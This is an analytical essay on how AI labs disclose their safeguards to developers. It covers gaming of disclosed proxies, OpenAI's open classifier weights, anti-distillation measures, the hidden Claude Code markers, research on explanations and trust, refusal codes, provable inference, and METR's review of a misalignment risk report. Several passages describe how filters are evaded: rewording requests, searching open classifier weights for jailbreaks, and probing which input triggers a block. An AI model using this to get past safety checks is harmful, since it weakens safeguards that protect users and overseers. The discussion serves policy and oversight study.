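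Cofone and Strandburg's main contribution is to work out when people can exploit a disclosure. Decision-makers usually can't observe what they care about, so they rely on a proxy, something observable that tends to go with it. People can game the decision only if the proxy is loosely tied to what matters, they can change the proxy with an effort that is worthwhile to them, and the change leads to a wrong decision.

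In one of their examples, police suspect travellers who buy plane tickets with cash at the last minute. A smuggler who learns this could book two weeks early with a credit card, but would then leave a trail of data and lose the freedom to travel at short notice. In another, a warehouse prefers tall applicants, and short applicants who learn this can't change their height. In a third, a borrower learns that late payments lower a credit score and starts paying on time. The borrower has then become a better risk, so the lender hasn't been fooled.

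Most of their cases concern loans, parole and jobs. Their optimism is harder to share for text filters, because rewording a request takes almost no effort. They acknowledge that scale makes successful gaming worse. One algorithm replaces many human decision-makers, so a trick that works once can work everywhere, with no judge or interviewer who might notice that people have started using it.

But disclosure should do less damage to a classifier that checks answers than to one that reacts to vocabulary. Words like "payload" are a poor guide to bad intentions, and anyone can leave them out. The content of the answer is a much better guide, since someone who wants working attack code needs the answer to contain it. If a lab says it can't explain a safeguard without ruining it, the safeguard may rely on a weak proxy for bad intentions. A better proxy would make the safeguard harder to evade and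 less likely to flag harmless work.

Rewording a request can also correct a safeguard's wrong decision. When Mike Loukides removed some alarming words from the description of his news digest, he did what an attacker would do, but the request he got through was harmless. Cofone and Strandburg count this as error correction, which benefits society. A lab that treats every reworded request as evasion will overestimate the harm of explaining its safeguards.

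*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, an economic model from 2020, identifies a broad set of conditions under which a firm gains by making its algorithm transparent, even though users change their behaviour in response. Its results are mathematical and most relevant when a firm is trying to sort its users. A lab that wants to stop a determined attacker has a different problem, because adapting doesn't make the attacker harmless.

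Cofone and Strandburg expect decision-makers who benefit from secrecy to exaggerate the threat of gaming. Strandburg told NYU Law's *Inner Workings* that the gaming argument sometimes seemed to serve as "an excuse" to avoid harder questions about trade secrets. In a later article, *Algorithmic opacity as a principal-agent problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose a test for when the law should require disclosure despite concerns about gaming, based on the kinds of errors an algorithm makes and how its decisions affect different groups. For an AI lab, this could mean publishing false-positive rates for different kinds of work. Outsiders could then see whether a safeguard blocked rivals' harmless projects more often than other people's, and attackers would learn very little.

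### Five levels of disclosure

Banks and credit bureaus often disclose which factors they consider but not how much weight each gets. An AI lab could disclose at least five separate things.

| What the lab discloses | What an honest developer gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| That a safeguard exists | A possible cause to consider when an answer is poor | Almost nothing; most attackers assume it |
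| Which subjects it covers | A way to judge whether their own work is at risk, and to choose another model in advance | Some idea of what the lab isn't watching |
| That it acted on this request | An end to the search for a bug; something to report; a trial to leave out of a benchmark | A clear yes or no for each attempt |
| Why it acted | A chance to correct a misunderstanding or make a specific appeal | Possibly a pointer to what to change |
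| Its thresholds or weights | Little for most; researchers can inspect it for errors and bias | A copy to test in private, with no account to lose |

Listing the subjects a safeguard covers is risky mainly because it shows which subjects aren't covered. Cofone and Strandburg cite an argument by the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt that if a tax office reveals whom it audits, everyone else can cheat more safely. A lab can reduce this risk by naming broad subjects, such as biology, without listing every topic its classifiers cover.

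Notices on individual requests create a more serious conflict because the same information helps both honest users and attackers. A lab can make the notices harder for attackers to exploit by restricting accounts that trigger many flags. Bursztein warns that such limits have created a black market in accounts. They can also lock out an honest security engineer whose ordinary work sets off the classifier. Public arguments for and against these notices rely on reasoning and examples from other fields. To measure how much the notices help attackers, a lab would have to compare how often attacks succeed with and without them.

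Telling users only which category triggered a block gives developers most of the benefit of an explanation and adds little risk. An attacker who asks for malware and is told the reason is "cybersecurity" learns almost nothing beyond the fact of the block. A developer who asked about a password form may be surprised by the same reason, and it helps them work out what went wrong. Highlighting the exact phrase that raised the score would help the developer even more, but it would also help an attacker decide what to rewrite.

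### OpenAI's open classifiers

OpenAI took the most extreme of these steps in late October 2025, when it released the weights of two classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, as free downloads. Nolan (2025) explains in *OpenAI’s new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak* that a business can write its rules in ordinary language and have the classifier apply them to requests and answers. Previously, a firm that wanted its own classifier had to collect examples of forbidden content and retrain it whenever the rules changed.

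David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, objected that the release would help attackers as well as defenders. Someone who has the weights can run automated searches through hundreds of thousands of prompts without anyone noticing. Researchers have found that some attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones, so the release might harm more than just the businesses that installed these classifiers.

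Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepted there might be "short-term pain" but thought that sharing how defences work makes them robust in the long run, which is close to Kerckhoffs's view. This depends on someone fixing the weaknesses people find, and on the fixes reaching users. A lab can update a classifier on its own servers for everyone at once, but a business that downloaded one in 2025 may still be running the old version long after its flaws become public.

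Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thought secrecy would not stop determined attackers. His group had stumbled on a method that got past the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. He considered open classifiers useful against less determined people. His argument against relying on secrecy is strong, but less determined people can copy the methods that determined attackers publish. All three experts spoke within about a week of the release, too early to know whether it had led to more attacks.

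The release included weights but didn't answer the questions developers usually have. Someone could download both classifiers and still not know what rules a particular company had written for them, or whether a safeguard had acted on a given ChatGPT request. This isn't a flaw in the release, since OpenAI meant the classifiers as tools for businesses. But a lab could publish all its weights and leave developers as puzzled as before, and it doesn't need to publish any to tell them every time a safeguard acts.

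### Distillation

Distillation makes the best case for a hidden safeguard, because the attacker wants the answers as training material. Suppose a rival collects 1,000,000 answers from a model and the lab recognises a fifth of the requests. If the lab refuses those, the rival has 800,000 good answers and knows exactly which 200,000 requests to send again from other accounts. If the lab quietly weakens them, the rival has 1,000,000 answers but doesn't know which ones are poor. Suppose the rival then tries to sort them and judges each answer correctly 80% of the time:

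- Good answers kept: 80% of 800,000 = 640,000
- Poor answers kept by mistake: 20% of 200,000 = 40,000
- Share of the final set that is poor: 40,000 ÷ 680,000 ≈ 5.9%

The rival ends up with fewer good answers than if the lab had refused, and with some bad ones mixed in. The lab gains less when the rival can check the results, for example by running tests on code.

The lab can easily target the wrong users. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for AI labs, lists common methods of unauthorised distillation, such as asking a model to explain in detail how it grades another model's answers. It adds that all of these methods also have harmless uses. Anthropic describes a typical prompt that asks for a careful data analysis with complete reasoning. The prompt looks ordinary until tens of thousands of variations arrive from coordinated accounts. The company says that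 three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy developer could reach without copying anything.

A lab can announce that it degrades answers for people who copy its models with little loss of effectiveness, because a rival who knows the policy still can't tell which answers were degraded. Only a notice on each affected request would undermine the defence. Google has disclosed about this much in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), where its Threat Intelligence Group mentions "real-time proactive defenses that can degrade student model performance". The student model is the copy. Google doesn't explain how these defences work or whether a customer would be told about them.

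The phrase needn't mean that Google gives anyone wrong answers. Google already shows users a summary of Gemini's reasoning instead of the full text, which gives people copying the model less to train on without changing the answer. Someone used over 100,000 prompts in one campaign to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, and Google says it detected the attempt in real time. Google also says that such attempts come from researchers as well as companies. If one of its defences does alter answers, a false alarm could corrupt an academic's data without anyone noticing.

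In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's answers less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". It can keep that promise only as far as it can tell illicit distillers from legitimate customers. Fable 5, released that June, has a visible safeguard against distillation. This suggests that Anthropic thought a visible safeguard was worth having even against distillation, though it doesn't rule out hidden measures elsewhere.

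Anthropic was using a hidden measure at the time, though its purpose was to identify users. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that a version of Claude Code released on 2 April checked whether people who connected through a proxy, an intermediary server, seemed to be in China or linked to a Chinese AI lab. The program recorded the result in small changes to the system prompt, such as a different apostrophe. The release notes didn't mention the check. After users exposed the markers around the end of June, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team called them an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation. He said the team now had stronger protections and was removing the markers. There is no evidence that the markers changed anyone's answers.

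The web developer Thereallo (2026), who analysed the code, thought the purpose made sense but found the method "weird". Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, quotes Thereallo's suggestion that Anthropic could have sent the same information in a documented field and announced it in the release notes. Thereallo also thought the check mostly caught "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things". The Reddit user who exposed the markers said skilled attackers could easily avoid them. Avoiding a check is easier once people know about it, so the markers may have caught some resellers during the three months they were secret. Anthropic would have to publish how many resellers it caught for anyone to judge whether the markers were justified.

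Secrecy was also unreliable protection, because the code ran on customers' own computers, where anyone with enough patience could find it. Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude Code at work, citing "back-door risks". Alibaba is not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had accused it of the largest distillation attack yet on Claude. Even so, people who discover one undisclosed function in a program that can read their files and run commands will reasonably wonder about others. ModemGuides' *Claude Code Leak* (2026) had already reported in March that people reading leaked source code had found a feature that inserted fake tools to poison competitors' copies. That report is second-hand, and it is weak evidence that Anthropic ever used such a feature on customers.

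Anthropic has been more open about watermarks, hidden patterns that identify text as written by an AI model. It tells all its customers that newer Claude models add them, but lets only eligible organisations use the tool that detects them. Someone who tries to remove a watermark therefore has no easy way to check whether they succeeded.

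## Which explanations have been shown to calibrate trust?

A notice that helps attackers a little may still be worth sending if it helps honest developers a lot. People can trust a system too much as well as too little, so a lab can't judge a notice only by whether developers trust the model more after reading it. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on how people use automated systems, Lee and See give examples of both mistakes. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system and drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

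Calibrated trust avoids both mistakes. People can also trust a system's functions separately, which Lee and See call functional specificity. A developer who knows about Claude Fable 5.2's training-time limit can trust the model with a web page but check its GPU kernels carefully. A developer who has only heard that "Claude holds back" can do little except trust it less for everything.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. A developer may distrust a model and use it anyway because of a deadline. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't show whether people rely on a system at the right times.

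### Measuring reliance

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a developer accepts 80% of its answers at random. The developer's average trust roughly matches the model's accuracy, but the developer still accepts 80% of the wrong answers. To detect this, researchers set tasks with known solutions, let the system get some of them wrong, and compare how often people accept its right and wrong answers.

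In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Without an explanation, people accept 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, they accept 85% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones.

- Right answers accepted: 56 without the explanation, 68 with it
- Wrong answers accepted: 8 without it, 13 with it
- Gap between the two acceptance rates: 30 points without it, 20 with it

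The explanation raised trust but made people worse at telling good answers from bad ones. With it, people accepted 12 more good answers and five more bad ones, so it does harm on balance if accepting a bad answer is more than 2.4 times as harmful as accepting a good one is helpful.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI adviser about as accurate as they were. People were more likely to accept its recommendations when it explained them, whether or not the recommendations were correct. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Supporting details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its details contradicted each other.

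Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) compared an explanation of the factors behind each prediction with a simple confidence score. Only the score helped people judge when to follow the model. It still didn't make their final decisions more accurate, because people also need information the model lacks to correct its mistakes.

Explanations calibrate trust better when they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with a total of 731 people. In most of the experiments, participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. How often people followed bad advice depended on how hard the explanation was to use and on how much money they could earn by being right.

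A fallback notice resembles a confidence score because it identifies a particular answer as the work of a weaker model. A general description of a lab's classifiers applies equally to every answer, so it can't help anyone pick out the bad ones. This is an inference, since none of these four teams tested a notice about a safeguard. Most research on notices and explanations of automated decisions has measured how people felt or what they did next.

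### A disappointing grade

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) describes an experiment with 103 people on an online course who graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh, lenient or careless graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned learners to one of three levels of explanation, then asked how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and whether they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Each learner's trust score, from 0 to 6, was the average of their answers.

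| What the learner saw | Average trust when the grade was lower than expected | Average trust when it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade alone | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and how the algorithm adjusted it | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| All this, plus the original peer grades and the adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

When learners saw only their grade, the disappointed ones trusted the system 1.16 points less than the others, or about one standard deviation. Explaining the procedure closed this gap, but adding the extra data brought it back. Kizilcec concluded that designers should aim for a moderate amount of transparency.

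Restored trust explains only part of why the gap between disappointed and satisfied learners closed. Disappointed learners who read about the procedure scored 0.70 points higher than those who saw only a grade, while satisfied learners who read about it scored 0.48 points lower. The second difference may be due to chance, since Kizilcec found no reliable effect of transparency on satisfied learners. The exact sizes of both differences are uncertain because each transparency level had only 30 to 39 people, and fewer once they are split by disappointment.

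Kizilcec didn't check whether the grades were right, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's trust became better calibrated. A disappointed learner might have overrated a weak essay or had careless graders. The original grades may have lowered trust because they were confusing, which is one of Kizilcec's suggestions. They may also have given some learners a good reason for doubt, for example by showing that their graders disagreed widely. A lab that copied the middle level of explanation because it produced the most trust might withhold evidence developers need to notice a mistake.

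### Reasons with nothing in them

The middle explanation in Kizilcec's experiment mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". Few learners could have checked what that meant, and it may have reassured them mainly by sounding careful and fair.

An empty reason can change what people do. In an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues published in 1978, someone asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a request with no reason, 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. With 20 pages, 24% agreed whether the person gave the empty reason or none, and 42% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush.

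Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) gave 30 participants an app that recommended food, with a real explanation, an empty one or none. The empty explanation produced about as much trust as the real one. But with around ten people in each group, the team could reliably have detected only a very large difference, of roughly 1.3 standard deviations.

If developers react like the people in the photocopier queue, a vague line about safety may satisfy those who have lost a few seconds but not those who have lost a training run. A lab that tests its notices only by asking users whether they feel informed could easily choose one that contains no real explanation.

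### Removed posts on Reddit

Reddit offers far more data on what happens when people do or don't get a reason. Its volunteer moderators remove many posts, and the site doesn't automatically tell the author. A removed post also stays visible on the author's profile, so the removal can work much like a hidden safeguard.

For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 people a few hours after one of their posts was removed. The survey invitation was how 379 of them (41.8%) first learned of the removal. Over a third didn't understand why their post was removed, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate.

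About 40% had received an explanation, and they judged the removal fairer than those who had not (β = 0.384). β is the difference in the rating, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in the other factor. Receiving an explanation was much more weakly linked to willingness to post again (β = 0.088). Among people who got an explanation, those who learned something new from it thought the removal fairer (β = 0.200). Believing that a person rather than a bot had written it made no detectable difference.

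People who had read the community's rules before posting judged the removal less fair (−0.314). The paper's abstract states the reverse, but the regression table and the discussion of it both show this negative relationship. Fairness ratings were higher among people who found the rules clear (0.170) and slightly higher among those who had noticed that there were rules (0.068). Someone who reads the rules and tries to follow them has more reason to be angry when a moderator removes the post anyway. A security engineer who has studied a lab's usage policy may feel the same about a false positive.

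The survey can't show that the explanations caused the better ratings, because communities that explain removals may also moderate more carefully. Jhaver and colleagues also didn't judge whether each removal was justified, which they say they couldn't do as outsiders. A rating of "fair" therefore counts as a success in the survey whether the removal was correct, which suggests good calibration, or mistaken, which suggests overtrust.

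### What people did next

Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert followed people's later behaviour in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. People who got explanations were less likely to have another post removed, according to the summary quoted in *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a thread on a forum about moderation software. Explanations written by human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. The Warrington College of Business reported similar results in 2026 from about 10,000 users in 40 communities. People broke fewer rules after a removal, and the effect was stronger when they received an explanation or guidelines.

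*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) complicates the advice to explain more. It examined 11.8 million removal messages from 2021 to 2025 and estimated how likely each recipient was to post much less afterwards ("self-censorship"), keep breaking rules ("resistance") or do neither ("compliance"). Messages from bots had the best results, with an average probability of self-censorship 0.072 lower than for messages from a moderator's personal account and 0.085 lower than for those from a shared team account.

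Bots and people deal with different cases. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 55% of the bots' messages concerned account issues, such as a new account, compared with 15% of those from personal accounts. An author whose account is too new has nothing to feel ashamed of and only has to wait. But the bots' advantage appeared in every category of violation, so the mix of cases can't fully explain it. Zhou and colleagues think people take an automatic decision less personally. The apparent source made no difference in the survey by Jhaver and colleagues, but that survey had a much smaller sample and measured a different outcome.

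Longer, more elaborate messages were associated with more resistance, while messages that gave causes were associated with less. The link between length and resistance was over four times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account issues. Moderators may write longer messages to people who are already causing trouble, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causation. They also studied only removals that came with a message, so they couldn't compare sending an explanation with sending no message.

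*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) provides stronger evidence because it describes a randomised experiment. Reddit showed some users the relevant rules while they were writing. Its automatic moderator removed 34.9% fewer of their posts than of the control group's. But when these users still posted, human moderators were 17.7% more likely to remove the post. The researchers suspect that some people gave up on forbidden posts, while others changed the wording just enough to get past the automatic moderator.

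A fall in automatic removals alone doesn't show that people have understood a rule. If a lab explained its flags better and then flagged fewer requests, some developers might have clarified harmless requests, while other users might have learned to disguise harmful ones. To find out, the lab would have to examine a sample of the requests that now got through.

### Yelp's hidden filter

The review site Yelp hides reviews that its software classifies as unreliable. *User Attitudes towards Algorithmic Opacity and Transparency in Online Reviewing Platforms* (Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2019) describes how Yelp conceals this from the reviewers. While logged in, they see their own filtered reviews among the recommended ones, as if everyone could read them. They can find out that a review is hidden only by logging out or using another account. Many business owners suspected that Yelp filtered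 good reviews to punish firms that didn't buy advertising, which Yelp denied.

The researchers analysed 458 posts by 242 users in forum threads about the controversy, so their counts don't show how common any opinion was among Yelp's users. Opinion on whether Yelp should filter reviews at all was almost evenly divided, with 33 users questioning it and 32 defending it. But 24 users objected to Yelp hiding the filter's existence, and nobody defended that. Nineteen objected to Yelp keeping the filter's workings secret, and four defended it. Mowshowitz made a similar distinction in June 2026, accepting Anthropic's refusal to help competitors but not its decision to hide the refusal.

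The team then interviewed 15 Yelp users and used a tool called ReVeal to show them which of their reviews Yelp had filtered. Some said they would leave the site because it had deceived them. Others planned to write reviews to suit the algorithm. The researchers didn't follow up to see whether people did what they said.

In 2010, Yelp released a video about its review filter and then added a section for filtered reviews. RPI's *Online Reviews* (2024) describes how researchers tested the effect on reviewers' behaviour by comparing reviews of over 1,000 restaurants on Yelp with reviews of the same restaurants on TripAdvisor, which kept its filter secret. After the disclosure, Yelp's reviews became fewer, shorter and more negative relative to TripAdvisor's.

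This apparent drawback of transparency could partly be a benefit. Reviews would become rarer and more negative if writers of fake praise gave up once they understood the filter, but also if honest customers stopped writing because they feared it. The researchers would need to know which reviews were genuine to tell the two apart.

### Appeals and suspicion

A lab can also let people contest a decision. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested several forms of appeal in a large online experiment. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made an automated moderation decision seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control. Participants used their appeals to object to the particular decision, the use of automation and moderation itself.

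An appeal that corrects mistakes can be useful even if it doesn't make anyone feel better. The experiment measured people's perceptions, not how many wrong decisions an appeal could reverse. That number matters more for calibration, because people should trust an appeal only as far as it works.

People may also resent a block because it implies an accusation. Knowles, D'Cruz and colleagues (2022) propose in *Humble Machines* that many people distrust AI because they think it distrusts them, and fear that it will wrongly class them as untrustworthy. They suggest designing systems that gather more information before judging someone, sometimes trust a person despite doubts to learn whether caution was necessary, and leave unclear cases undecided.

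The proposal by Knowles and colleagues is a poster without data, but it fits the reaction to safeguards well. A developer who is told that a request was blocked for "cybersecurity" learns the reason but is also treated as a possible criminal. If the proposal is right, a clearer explanation won't remove that insult. Asking the developer what the code is for might, but an attacker can lie, so a lab would need a way to check the answer.

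### When a language model refuses

In *"As an AI language model, I cannot"*, Joel Wester and colleagues (2024) compared several ways for a chatbot to refuse a request. Participants found brief refusals the most frustrating and least useful when they gave no reason. They generally liked refusals that steered them towards something else the chatbot could do.

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Mingqian Zheng and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. They liked partial compliance most, where the model gives general information but leaves out details that someone could act on. It reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. People's motives for asking made very little difference to their ratings.

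A lab guided only by such ratings might weaken its answers without telling users, much as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Participants judged the responses but did not build anything with them. A developer who receives a pleasant, general answer about distributed training may be satisfied until the program fails. The result supports partial answers as a courtesy, provided that they also include a notice that something has been left out.

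### From students and forum users to developers

Developers differ from these participants in ways that could change the results in either direction. Lee and See cite research from 1996 in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. If developers resemble the pilots, experiments on students will underestimate how readily developers accept a wrong answer. However, Lee and See also cite a study in which people with a more trusting attitude to automation noticed more of its failures (53.4%, compared with 18.7% for the rest).

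A developer can also check many answers quickly by running the code, which a Reddit user or a student with a grade can't do. The experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that easy checks reduce overreliance. Running the code helps least, though, with the question that led to the accusations of sabotage, because a test suite can show that a kernel is slow but not whether a safeguard made it slow.

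The Reddit results apply best to whether people know that something happened. Without a notice, two in five authors in the survey missed the removal of their own post, and a slightly weaker answer is harder to notice than a missing post. The results on tone and length apply less well, because Reddit's moderators want people to change their behaviour, whereas a developer with a false positive has usually done nothing wrong and needs to know whether to rephrase the request, switch models or carry on.

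Notices may also fail to address doubts about a company's purpose. In Lee and See's account, people base their trust on a system's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers had in mind. A notice that names the fallback model gives information about performance and process. The developers who accused Anthropic in November 2026 doubted the company's purpose, and a notice from that same company gave them little independent evidence about it.

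## What do labs now tell developers, and what is still missing?

Anthropic has told developers much more about its safeguards since it apologised for hiding one. Its API now gives the code "frontier_llm" as the reason when it blocks a request about frontier model development, as the company promised in a June statement to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic lists four other codes. "Cyber" and "bio" cover hacking and biology, "reasoning_extraction" covers attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning, and "general_harms" covers other forbidden uses. For every code except "reasoning_extraction", Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger it. The code can also be missing, which Anthropic describes as normal. The code comes with a sentence of explanation, which is usually vague. In a sample from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, the explanation mentions only "violative cyber content" and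 Anthropic's usage policy.

Anthropic's guides are inconsistent on some points. In a billing guide, Anthropic lists three codes, leaving out "frontier_llm", and says the model's own refusals carry the same "refusal" field as a classifier's. In its streaming guide, Anthropic ties that field to classifiers. A developer who wants to count every refusal should check the text of the answers as well as the field.

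OpenAI's notices differ by product, from an error on the API to a notice in Codex that another model has taken over. Google's 2025 documentation for its Gemini API described codes such as "SAFETY" and "PROHIBITED_CONTENT", and ratings of how likely a text was to be harmful in categories such as harassment. Developers could loosen some of the safety filters themselves. Google had a general "OTHER" code but no code for work on competing models.

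### Access for people who can prove who they are

Anthropic and OpenAI relax some safeguards for professionals they have vetted. OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber, and in August 2025 it announced a similar programme for life scientists. Security workers whose requests keep getting blocked on Anthropic's Opus models can apply to its Cyber Verification Program. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

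Neither of Anthropic's programmes is for machine-learning developers. A biologist can show that she works for a hospital, but a startup that trains models would have to show that it isn't a competitor, and Anthropic would be judging its own possible rivals. Vetting also wouldn't remove the training-time limit, because that limit applies to Mythos 5.2 as well as Fable 5.2, as Cornelißen notes.

### One wrongly flagged request

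Suppose a small company is training a model to remove dust spots from scanned photographs. When its machine-learning engineer adds a fourth graphics card, the training program freezes. She asks Claude Fable 5 to find the fault, using a coding agent she built on Anthropic's API. The agent sends her question with 16 files, including one from a public library for distributing training across many chips. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists distributed training infrastructure under frontier LLM development. The classifier flags the request, although the company has never built a language model.

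The engineer receives a response that counts as a success but, as usual, contains an empty answer. Its other fields give the category ("frontier_llm"), a one-sentence explanation, and the number of tokens the model read, but her agent may show her only the empty answer.

She also pays for the refusal. Anthropic charges for refusals in the "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction" categories even when the model has written nothing. It does this to make large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards more expensive. If her files come to 150,000 tokens (word fragments), the refusal costs $1.50 at Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million tokens.

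A developer can opt in to a fallback with one setting in her program. The API then retries a refused request on the model Anthropic recommends for that category of refusal, if there is one. The response then includes a marker with the category and the names of both models. She can't look up in advance which model will take over, because Anthropic doesn't publish its default choices for each model, but she can instead name up to three fallback models herself.

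The setting doesn't carry over to requests that her tools make on their own. If the agent hands part of the job to a subagent that has no fallback, that part may come back empty while the rest of the work looks complete. Someone who finds the gap a week later could easily take it for sabotage. Anthropic advises developers to log every refusal and every fallback answer, and to set an alert for when the two counts differ.

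The engineer still doesn't know what triggered the flag, because the response doesn't identify the offending part. It could be anything the model read, including search results and stored memories. If only one of the 16 files is responsible, she can find it in four tests by sending half of the remaining files each time. But she would pay for every refused test, and her tests would look to Anthropic much like those of an attacker trying to learn what the classifier blocks.

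Reporting the mistake may improve the classifier, but it may not help her. Anthropic invites users of its apps to "Send feedback" about wrong blocks and says the reports help it narrow the safeguards. It doesn't promise to reply, reverse the decision or exempt her project. If she suspects a fault in Claude Code, she could send the session ID, which Edwin Arbus asked for in November, to identify the relevant records. She would need to send it soon, because Anthropic deletes nearly all Fable 5 traffic after 30 days.

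Account bans come closer to having a real appeals process. Anthropic lets customers contest a ban and publishes the number of bans, appeals and reversals in its Transparency Hub. The share of appeals that succeed doesn't measure how often bans are mistaken, because many people who are wrongly banned never appeal.

### The missing false-positive rate

Even with a perfect notice, the engineer wouldn't know how often the classifier makes this mistake. Anthropic justifies charging for some refusals by saying that, as of September 2026, it measures "low volumes of false positives" in those categories. Its help page says false-positive rates are lowest in those categories, but Anthropic gives no figure in either place.

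Few people ask about training models, so even a small number of false positives could make up most of the flags in that category. The engineer needs to know what share of the flags in her field are wrong.

Anthropic's published figures, such as the share of sessions in which Fable 5's safeguards acted, combine correct and mistaken flags. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 falls back less often than Fable 5 on cybersecurity requests and never on biology requests. This comparison could help a developer choose between the two models, but it doesn't include an error rate for either.

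Measuring the share of wrong flags wouldn't take much work. If reviewers read 400 randomly chosen flags and find that half are harmless, the true share is probably within five percentage points of that (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.049). The lab could publish this share for each category every few months, and it's hard to see how that would help an attacker. Reviewers would still have to agree on what counts as harmless, which is difficult when a lab restricts ordinary engineering because of who might benefit.

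### Promises that customers can't check

Anthropic's most important statement about the November rumour was that it does not degrade answers about AI research while customers are using the model. Notices to developers cannot prove this, because a lab that secretly degraded answers would not send one either.

A lab can at least make the promise precise. It could keep a dated page that lists, for each model, every kind of change it may make to a request or an answer and says which changes come with a notice. Anthropic's statements are scattered among launch posts, system cards, help pages and an employee's posts on X. A lab could also write the promise into its customer contracts, so that a deceived customer could sue. Even without a contract, a false public promise may break consumer-protection law, such as the US ban on deceptive business practices. Legal risk makes employees less willing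 to approve a hidden change, though it doesn't reveal one.

Cryptography offers a more direct check. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), Roy Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that users today can't confirm which model wrote an answer. Their prototype, FlashProve, uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone ran a computation correctly, which can keep some inputs secret. The lab first publishes a commitment, a cryptographic value that ties it to one specific model. It then proves that this model produced a particular answer, and the customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

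If a lab secretly added a steering vector or a small set of retrained weights, the computation would no longer match the sealed model, and the lab couldn't produce a valid proof. Extra text in the prompt would be harder to catch because the right model would still have produced the answer. To expose it, the proof would also have to show the customer the model's exact input. Like the tests that compare a model's answers, the proof couldn't reveal a limit added during training.

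The main obstacle is the amount of computing that proofs require. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as generating it. Customers could ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen answers, as long as the lab couldn't predict which ones. But Fable 5's hidden safeguard affected only about 0.03% of traffic, so customers would need proofs of about 10,000 answers to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected answer (1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Those proofs would take as much computing as 700,000 to 950,000 ordinary answers. Companies working in the restricted area would need far fewer proofs.

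### Outside reviewers

Someone with access to a lab's servers could check the same promise without cryptography by reading the code that handles requests and comparing it with what the lab tells customers. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving a team from METR "employee-like access". It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

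METR's review of 20 October came out of an earlier arrangement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They attributed much less of the low risk to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

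METR's reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review, but it made no cuts, and METR says that it changed none of its conclusions before publication. The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. A reviewer who reads only a company's account of its safeguards can find weak arguments and contradictions but will usually miss a measure that the account leaves out.

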